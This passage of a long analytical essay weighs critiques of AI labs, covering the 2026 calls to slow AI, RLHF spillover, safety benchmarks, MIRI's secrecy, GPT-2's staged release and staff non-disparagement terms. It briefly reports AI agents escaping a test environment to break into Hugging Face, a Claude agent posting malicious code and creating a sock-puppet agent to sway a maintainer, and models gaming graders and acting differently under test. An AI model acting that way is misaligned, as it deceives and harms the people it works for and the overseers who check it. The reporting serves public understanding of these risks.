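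The heads of the three leading labs were more willing to sign the second statement, a single sentence that TIME printed in full. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out that the statement's signers emphasised extinction but did not call for any restrictions. The superintelligence letter attracted over 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, but its signers wanted to forbid what the labs were trying to build, and lab leaders would not endorse limits on their own work until 2026.

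In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and over 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

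The signers were insiders, so their letter is not an outside critique, but they had taken up an argument that outsiders had made for years. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, the head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause, only the option of one.

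The signers explained their caution by the pressure on each company not to slow down alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced, but whatever its rivals do, it does better commercially by racing. Without an enforceable agreement, they all race. But Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, warned in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that companies that agreed among themselves to hold back could currently face antitrust claims.

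### Amodei's change of position

On 12 September 2026, Amodei went further than the July letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

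He wrote that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but the signers had also wanted time for governments to develop rules and oversight, and officials could have started that work without a more powerful model to study. Three years later, the employees complained in their letter that such tools did not exist.

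Amodei proposed three steps. Labs would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step unilaterally. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would let the government block dangerous training or releases and would require labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next.

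That wait is short compared with the delay he hopes for. In September, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If the waits were the only source of delay, it would take four to six of them to gain one year, and eight to twelve to gain two. Models that help build their successors could become dangerous in fewer generations than that. Other parts of his plan, particularly the power to block training, might add more time.

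Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic's leaders would stop if they no longer believed this. Critics can't easily hold him to that unless he explains what evidence would change his mind.

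### How much of the critics' case the labs accept

The labs' leaders now agree with much of the critics' diagnosis, including that competition makes AI more dangerous and that its abilities are growing too fast. They accept less of the critics' remedy. Most of the slowdown the leaders propose depends on laws or agreements that do not exist, and they have kept releasing stronger models in the meantime. They also do not accept Hoffman's original conclusion that a safety-minded lab can make the world less safe just by competing. On the scale used for other critiques, Anthropic has changed a practice by admitting outside evaluators but has not changed its strategy.

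Events probably did more than critics to change the labs' position. The labs did not pause in the three years after the 2023 letter, but they acted within months of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI stopped some of its frontier development after the attack. In September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pressure from employees probably helped too, since a frontier lab can't easily replace its researchers. The critics' main contribution was to have a proposal ready when the labs became frightened.

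A lab also gives up less by asking for a slowdown than by beginning one. Karpf noted that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal, and he objected to letting the industry police itself. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found little hurry to act in Washington. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reported that David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture" when leaders of the big labs repeated their calls for strict limits at the start of December. If Congress passes nothing, the labs will have supported a slowdown without having to carry out most of it.

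### Bengio's appeal to safety staff

On 8 October 2026, Bengio addressed a letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He no longer expects enough regulation in time, and he wrote that for years he had played down warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He did not condemn people who stay at the labs, and he admitted that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

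He rejected the argument that the United States must build such AI before China does, and each company's belief that it must build it before the others. In his view, neither country and none of the companies is ready to do so safely, so it makes little difference who wins. This contradicts the main premise of Anthropic's strategy, that the world is better off if a careful company is in front.

His advice depends on what safety staff do for a lab. If their work mainly reassures customers and regulators, their leaving would make powerful models harder to sell and slow the lab down. If they catch dangerous faults that others would miss, the lab might go just as fast without them and be less safe. Benton described former colleagues who felt unable to leave because they expected less conscientious people to replace them. Each description probably fits some staff, so a researcher who blocks risky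 releases has a much better reason to stay than one whose work mostly makes the product easier to sell.

Bengio also has an interest in the answer, since he was recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero has no shareholders, which removes one of the pressures that changed OpenAI, but OpenAI had none either until it took investors' money to pay for computing power. Bengio says LawZero has a plan to secure billions more, so donors should ask him what it would do if that money came with conditions.

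## Checking claims that safety research makes AI more capable

Safety researchers can speed up AI without founding or funding a lab, because anyone can use what they publish. Critics call this capability spillover. The claim to check is that a published method or test, made for safety, raises capabilities more than safety. The two have no common unit, so people arguing about this usually estimate how much sooner powerful AI will arrive, then ask whether the gain in safety was worth the lost time.

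A safety technique can turn an unreliable model into a product people will pay for. An insight into how models work can suggest better designs or training methods. A benchmark, or standard test, can give developers a target that they reach by making models more capable.

### Training from human feedback

The longest dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that has learned only from internet text continues whatever text it receives, which is often no use to the person asking. Developers who use RLHF ask people to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the usual formula is

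P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

An answer that scores 2 points higher than another should win about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model by trial and error until its answers score well.

Paul Christiano first wrote about the idea of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people's judgements rather than simulated ones. Christiano saw RLHF as a first step. He expected simple versions to run into trouble when people could no longer judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and he wanted a working version so researchers could study the failures and develop remedies. His colleagues completed their first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and OpenAI later built the technique into its products.

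After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, critics argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a safety technique, had made it possible. Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, arguing that RLHF was not yet important to AI companies' income, that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

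In return, he thought, researchers could test their predictions about how AI training fails instead of only arguing about them. He compared holding back methods that make AI do what people want with keeping the tax code painful so that voters will oppose new taxes.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He considered RLHF approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka put total investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, since an increase of 2% to 5% seemed plausible to him. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly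 towards building powerful AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least 4 to 8 weeks.

Much of the gap between Christiano's estimate of a few days and Habryka's of several weeks exists because they were estimating different things. Christiano estimated his own contribution, after allowing for what others would have done without him. Habryka estimated the effect of the product and doubted that others would have developed RLHF so soon.

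They also disagreed about how much RLHF improved the product. OpenAI trained its text-davinci-002 model to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly, and used RLHF for the next version, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed only modest differences between the two. He credited ChatGPT's success mainly to its easy chat format and to the public's surprise at how good language models had become. Another participant had tried the earlier model in conversation and found ChatGPT much better. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data.

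In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that threatened some of its users. Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that RLHF had turned chatbots into products companies could sell. A commenter replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft had probably trained it badly. Habryka's evidence depended on a guess, but he had a good point that a large reduction in embarrassing answers can matter much more to companies than a small improvement in the average answer.

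Another critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had no safety benefit either. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner" is the main effect of most research. That is fair, but it makes the case for RLHF depend on what safety researchers did with their head start. He conceded that he had expected more advanced methods, such as having AIs debate each other, to start working on fairly small models, and had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Researchers would therefore have lost less by waiting for larger models than he had thought.

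The claim that RLHF made ChatGPT possible is partly right. RLHF made language models easier to sell, but it was one of several causes of ChatGPT. It is still undecided whether RLHF added more to capability than to safety.

In November 2026 Christiano lectured in Toronto about AI systems that learn to game their grading. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary fix, because it rewards a model for high scores rather than for helping people. Christiano's example was a British government test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. It then set up a second agent that posed as a user and tried to convince the software's maintainer that the code was reasonable. Gibbs (2026) quotes him in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* saying that AI systems "can become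 aware that they are being tested".

This weakens Christiano's case for the benefits of RLHF, though it is not a recantation, because he had expected such failures from the start. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks that better grading will help only for the next few generations of models, and that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Researchers saw the problem early but still have no dependable solution. Christiano was an outsider in 2023 but has since joined OpenAI's board.

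### Interpretability and new designs

Interpretability research could make models more capable in a less visible way, because engineers who know how a model works may see how to improve it. The best-known case began with "induction heads", which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022. These parts of a language model look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next.

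That December, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues cited this work when they introduced H3, a design meant to process long texts with less computation than the transformer. They used a toy task based on induction heads to find out why earlier designs of this type fell short. Those designs were bad at recalling a particular word and comparing it with later ones, so the team built a component that could do both. Some AI safety researchers were alarmed that interpretability had apparently helped advance capabilities.

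H3 is weak evidence of a large spillover. The team also used an older recall task that did not come from interpretability, and might have found the same weakness using only that task. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks have worked less well than making the networks larger, and H3 did not replace the transformer. But Dao later co-developed Mamba, a related design that some companies combine with transformers.

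People who defend interpretability research as useful sometimes strengthen the case that it makes AI more capable. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates words to each other, with "numerous fundamental improvements". But the paper counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability, and those engineers would probably have done much of that work without any interest in safety.

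Researchers then argued about whether to keep some findings private. The 2023 post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* gives no general answer, because the decision depends on how much a finding helps safety compared with how easily developers can use it to build stronger models. One commenter saw no reason to treat the whole subject with special caution, arguing that interpretability researchers usually lack the specific reason for secrecy that physicists have when they suspect their work could produce a bomb. Another replied that anyone trying to build powerful AI as fast as possible would want to hire the field's leading researchers. Other supporters of interpretability proposed a network for sharing sensitive results privately across organisations.

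The H3 team's citation confirms the narrow claim that interpretability has contributed to work on new designs. It is unknown whether interpretability has helped capabilities more than safety, because nobody has measured what engineers gained from it.

### The Safetywashing study

The argument about benchmarks is easier to test, because researchers can run many models on the same benchmarks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They defined "safetywashing" as presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety.

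They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put the results on a common scale so that each test had the same average and spread. They then looked for the weighted sum of the 12 results that best separated the models:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's result on one test, and each w is that test's weight. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. It ranged from 4.85 for the strongest to −7.56 for the weakest.

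Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher result on a benchmark always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
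| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
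| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the first five benchmarks in the table tracked capability at least as closely as these tests tracked one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks tracked capability too closely. More capable models scored worse on safety benchmarks for sycophancy and weapons knowledge, so scaling up does not improve every aspect of safety.

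The choice of metric can determine whether safety research appears to make AI more capable. Calibration, for example, is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, gives them 0.09 and 0.24, because it also penalises wrong answers. On a general knowledge test, Brier score results had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

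### Working a correlation by hand

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for individual models, so readers can check a correlation by hand. GPQA can stand in for general ability. AgentHarm measures the fraction of a harmful task that a model completes, and its safety score is one minus that fraction. These are the six OpenAI models in the paper.

| Model | GPQA | Rank | AgentHarm safety | Rank |
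|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.2 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3 | 2 | 0.60 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.0 | 3 | 0.51 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.6 | 4 | 0.47 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50.3 | 5 | 0.42 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 6 | 0.31 | 6 |

If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Every difference in rank is zero, so the correlation is 1, which makes AgentHarm look like a perfect case of safetywashing. But for all 18 models with published scores, from eight developers, the squared differences add up to 857 and the correlation falls to about 0.1. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest difference, ranking 17th on GPQA and first on safety. It may be safe partly because it is too weak to finish a harmful task.

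Wang and colleagues had the same problem. With seven models, they found that those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents' actions, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

### What the correlations can't settle

A benchmark can correlate highly with general capabilities and still measure something that matters for safety. If more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, they are safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues argued that safety researchers should work on something else in such cases, because ordinary progress will probably fix the problem. They also accepted that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

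The study shows that capability raises many safety scores, but not that trying to raise those scores leads developers to make more capable models than they otherwise would. GPQA is probably the best candidate for such an effect, because its creators hoped it would help people learn to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and by 2026 Wang and colleagues were using it as one of their two measures of capability. But developers had plenty of other hard exams to aim at, so GPQA may have made little difference to how fast models improved.

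The paper's strongest conclusion, that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research, also goes beyond the evidence. The study's two main alignment benchmarks measure how much people like a chatbot's answers. Neither measures what a very capable AI would do when nobody can check it, which is what theorists worry about.

The Center for AI Safety had an interest in the results because its researchers had helped build WMDP and the collection of harmful requests used in the jailbreak test, both of which were rated well. But the study also rated ETHICS poorly, an earlier benchmark led by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre and co-wrote the study. This suggests that the team did not simply favour its own work.

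Later studies support the advice to measure how closely each safety benchmark tracks capability rather than guess. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separated honesty from accuracy by checking whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (correlation 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, found that more capable models were generally safer.

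It is also unclear whether safety is one property or many. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 37 kinds of behaviour and found that they tend to be correlated, much as different abilities are. Wang and colleagues found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same models differently. These results may be compatible, since tests that share a framework are more likely to agree than tests designed by different teams for different dangers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks that researchers had already defined. A developer could do well on nearly all of these benchmarks and still miss a new kind of failure.

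### What organisations changed

Frontier labs kept using RLHF despite the argument over it, and the technique is now standard. Christiano replied to his critics but did not change his work in response. He had left OpenAI to return to theoretical work in early 2021, well before ChatGPT, so the criticism can't explain that choice of topic.

Some organisations restricted what they published, but they started before the debate about H3. MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private, and Conjecture published a policy on handling dangerous information in July 2022. Anthropic and Google DeepMind continued to publish interpretability research.

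The Safetywashing study had a clearer effect on which topics researchers chose, at least among its own authors. Several of them later built MASK, which measures a kind of honesty that does not improve with scale. Safetywashing had also asked creators of new safety benchmarks to report how closely scores track capability. MASK and LPS-Bench both include this analysis, although the study may not have prompted the LPS-Bench team to do so.

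Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results on one bias test as evidence of safety, even though the test had a 76.8% correlation with capability. They wanted developers to claim a safety improvement only when it went beyond what greater capability alone would bring. No frontier lab seems to have adopted that as a rule.

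## Checking claims about secrecy and silenced staff

If published safety research can make AI more capable, an obvious precaution is to publish less. But organisations that tried this drew complaints that outsiders could no longer tell what they were doing. In 2015 Alexander thought OpenAI planned to share too much, and by 2019 other critics thought it was sharing too little.

A critic who says that an organisation hides too much should be able to say what it hid and who made a worse decision for not knowing. The opposite criticism, that it publishes too much, should come with an example of someone who used the published work to do harm they could not otherwise have done. Claims that an organisation silences its staff are usually the easiest to check, because lawyers put the terms in writing and former employees keep copies.

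### MIRI's private research

In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) announced that it was starting new lines of research while continuing agent foundations. It wanted to find a way to build AI whose reasoning people could follow, without relying on gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that trains modern neural networks. Its researchers would write software to test their ideas, so MIRI could use good engineers as well as an unusual kind of mathematician.

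In November 2018, Nate Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so results would stay inside the organisation unless someone specifically decided to release them. He said MIRI would not describe the technical details any time soon.

Soares worried that a better understanding of AI might help people build more powerful AI. He thought a discovery like interval arithmetic would be safe to share, because it tracks the rounding errors in a calculation without making the calculation faster. A discovery like probability theory might not be, because researchers relied on it to find methods that can recognise a picture of a cat, even though it can't do this itself. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make.

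He also thought secrecy would help his colleagues think. Many of them held back from new ideas until they had considered whether the ideas were dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. He doubted that outsiders would lose much, since few AI researchers found MIRI's half-finished theories useful.

Soares conceded that the danger was smaller if deep learning was already close to producing human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence how people built it. Deep learning has since advanced very quickly, so the policy probably prevented less harm than he feared. But he could not have known this in 2018, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if powerful AI came soon.

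He listed most of the objections himself. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, it would get less feedback from other scientists, and donors would struggle to judge whether the work deserved their money. The last problem appeared within weeks. Larks, the pseudonymous author of a yearly review of AI safety charities, had given to MIRI for years and admired its earlier work. In December 2018, Larks declined to donate because MIRI disclosed so little.

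MIRI could afford to lose some small donors because about two-thirds of the support it reported for 2020 came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had been unsure what to make of MIRI's research even in 2016, when reviewers could read the papers.

### What failed in 2020

In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Two years earlier, Soares had written that nobody involved expected the research to die soon.

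The admission covered only the programme begun in 2017, not agent foundations, which MIRI was still pursuing and partly publishing. In the same update, MIRI recommended Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", a new way to describe the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered.

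Soares did not know why the project had failed. He suggested that his team might have carried it out badly, that the problem might be too hard, or that the underlying theory might be wrong. Outside reviewers might have spotted a flaw in the theory sooner and saved MIRI some of the three years' work. But research this ambitious usually fails even when it is public, so one private failure is little evidence against secrecy.

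MIRI accepted from the start that outsiders couldn't check the work, so that objection is correct. It is still unclear whether secrecy damaged the research. MIRI does not seem to have published the technical details since, so other researchers still can't find out which approaches to avoid. This is a real drawback, and it has continued even though MIRI has lost hope in the project.

MIRI later became much more public. In 2018 Soares had written that MIRI was not trying to persuade or influence the wider field. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and that MIRI would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

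Critics of the secrecy policy probably did not cause this change of strategy. Bourgon explained the change by saying that safety research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the public and politicians had become much more willing to discuss extinction since the release of ChatGPT. Neither reason concerns whether outsiders could read MIRI's work.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The program could continue a passage of text fluently for several paragraphs. OpenAI released a small version but held back the full one because it feared people would use it to write spam, impersonate others online or produce misleading news. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months.

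Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of hype. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that OpenAI was spreading fear by exaggerating a model's danger and, separately, that withholding the model harmed research by preventing other scientists from reproducing the work.

Over the following months, OpenAI released larger versions, meaning ones with more parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of the four versions.

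| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The final version was twice the size of the one before it but scored only 0.19 points higher on credibility. OpenAI had therefore already released most of what a propagandist would want by August, and holding back the final version for another 11 weeks can't have prevented much.

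Other people were also able to build the full model. On 22 August, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy, which they estimated had taken about $50,000 worth of computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later ran Conjecture, had also made a copy, but decided not to release it after discussions with OpenAI's staff and others. OpenAI had hoped its example would encourage this kind of caution, as it did with Leahy, but a single developer who disagreed could still make a model public.

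When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Outsiders found more reason for concern. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, which studies terrorism and extremism, showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies. In October, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, had used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid health programme and submitted them to a US government website, where they made up 55% of all comments received. He then told officials and withdrew them.

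Weiss's experiment raises problems for both the critics and OpenAI. The critics had called the danger exaggerated, but one student with ordinary equipment could overwhelm a public consultation. OpenAI had released only the smaller versions of its model by then, so its precautions had not kept people from gaining this ability.

No wave of serious misuse followed the full release. The staged schedule can't explain that, because anyone could download the model from November onward. The charge of hype was partly correct. OpenAI overestimated the harm GPT-2 itself would do, but it was right about the kinds of harm such programs make possible. In May 2024 it reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its later models, and that none of the campaigns had gained much of an audience by using them.

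The charge of secrecy was correct for nearly nine months, until OpenAI ended the secrecy. Critics may have sped up that decision, but OpenAI had planned from the start to review the policy. The critics had no lasting success, because in 2020 OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and sold access to it. This made misuse easier to stop and also brought in money.

### Karen Hao's report and its reception

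The GPT-2 dispute was about a product, but in February 2020 Karen Hao published a broader charge against OpenAI in *MIT Technology Review*, based on three days at its office and interviews with nearly three dozen people. She reported that competition and the need for money had worn away the organisation's founding ideals of openness and collaboration. Many current and former employees spoke to her only anonymously, some because they feared retaliation. She also described a large, unannounced research project to train a model on images, text and other data.

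Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, responded on Twitter that OpenAI should be more open. The company did not speak to Hao again for three years. In 2025 Hao published parts of the email Altman had sent to staff. Altman wrote that it was "a fair criticism" that people's idea of OpenAI differed from the reality, but he wanted to address this by adjusting what the company told the public. He considered the leak of internal documents the most serious issue, and OpenAI had already begun to investigate it.

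Hao's claim that OpenAI was becoming more secretive has held up. Altman privately accepted much of it, and OpenAI went on to disclose less about each major model. On the scale used for other critiques, OpenAI responded only in words. Hao had documents and witnesses, but she had not identified a specific rule that OpenAI could repeal, and becoming more open would have meant giving up a commercial advantage.

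### OpenAI's exit agreements

Four years later, another journalist did find such a rule. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them, for life, to criticise the company. It also forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, did not sign, though he believed refusing would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

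Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, that the provision should not have existed, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. On 22 May Piper published company documents, including papers Altman signed in April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' shares. He may not have read them closely, but nobody had concealed them from him.

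On 23 May OpenAI began telling former employees that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. The reversal took one day, counting to Altman's promise, or six, counting to the release.

The critique proved correct, and OpenAI changed a practice. That change is unusually easy to attribute to the critique. Altman said that staff had been revising the standard exit papers for about a month, which may be true. But new papers would have protected only people who had not yet left, and OpenAI did not release people from papers they had already signed until after Piper's report.

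The release did not settle every complaint about OpenAI's contracts. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had made employees give up their right to rewards for reporting wrongdoing and seek the company's permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

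### The same charge against Anthropic

At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had also asked people to sign non-disparagement agreements and to keep them secret. He relied on private information he could not share, so readers had no way to check the claim.

Anthropic largely confirmed the claim within a week. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that the company had routinely included such terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had been removing them since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission, and that it would not enforce the old terms against anyone who wanted to raise a safety concern. He denied that Anthropic had ever threatened anyone's vested shares.

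McCandlish also wrote that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal that they had signed. Neel Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic before joining Google DeepMind, disputed this, saying his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms. He added that Anthropic had since released him from it.

The evidence supports Habryka's claim, with the important difference that nobody has shown that Anthropic used shares as a threat. McCandlish says the change began a month before Habryka's post and about a week after OpenAI released its former employees. If so, Piper's report probably did more to cause the change than Habryka's post did, although she was writing about a different company. Habryka's post got Anthropic to announce the change, which people bound by the secrecy terms might not have heard about.

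### Why these critiques worked so quickly

Piper had the contracts, so OpenAI couldn't dispute what they contained. Readers could also see that something was wrong whether or not they thought AI was dangerous. A company founded for the public good had threatened to take away shares that people had already earned, to stop them criticising it. This looked bad to almost everyone, including OpenAI's current employees, many of whom had most of their wealth in the same shares and expected to leave one day.

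The remedy also required little of OpenAI. The company said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, so it gave up a threat but no money. It did not have to delay a model, reveal a technical secret or admit that its research was going badly. Satisfying the critiques of secrecy would have required MIRI to publish work it considered possibly dangerous and OpenAI to hand its rivals a product. Asking what an organisation would have to give up to satisfy a critique helps a lot in predicting how it will respond.

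This also limits what such a victory proves. A company that repeals an indefensible contract in six days has shown that it dislikes scandal, but it might still suppress criticism when tolerating it would hurt the company's interests.

### After the exit terms changed

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts their complaint that confidentiality agreements still stopped them from voicing concerns. Unlike non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to express opinions, these agreements forbid them to reveal facts. The signers wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against staff who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

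Platformer complained that the signers gave few details about what OpenAI had done wrong. But if the signers were right that staff were being silenced, they couldn't have given many. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson agreed that debate was crucial and pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee. But a hotline run by the company does not help someone who thinks its leaders are the problem.

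Two people who left OpenAI that year described limits on what they could publish there. In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of human-level AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for such AI, left in October and also complained of increasingly tight limits on his published research (Fortune, 2024). Brundage had shown Altman a draft of his farewell post and was otherwise polite about the company, so his agreement with Kokotajlo is good evidence that the limits were real. It does not show that the limits were unreasonable, because any company reviews what its researchers publish.

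### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises *The Wall Street Journal*'s account. In September, an article had described the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model. The design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, a private messaging service.

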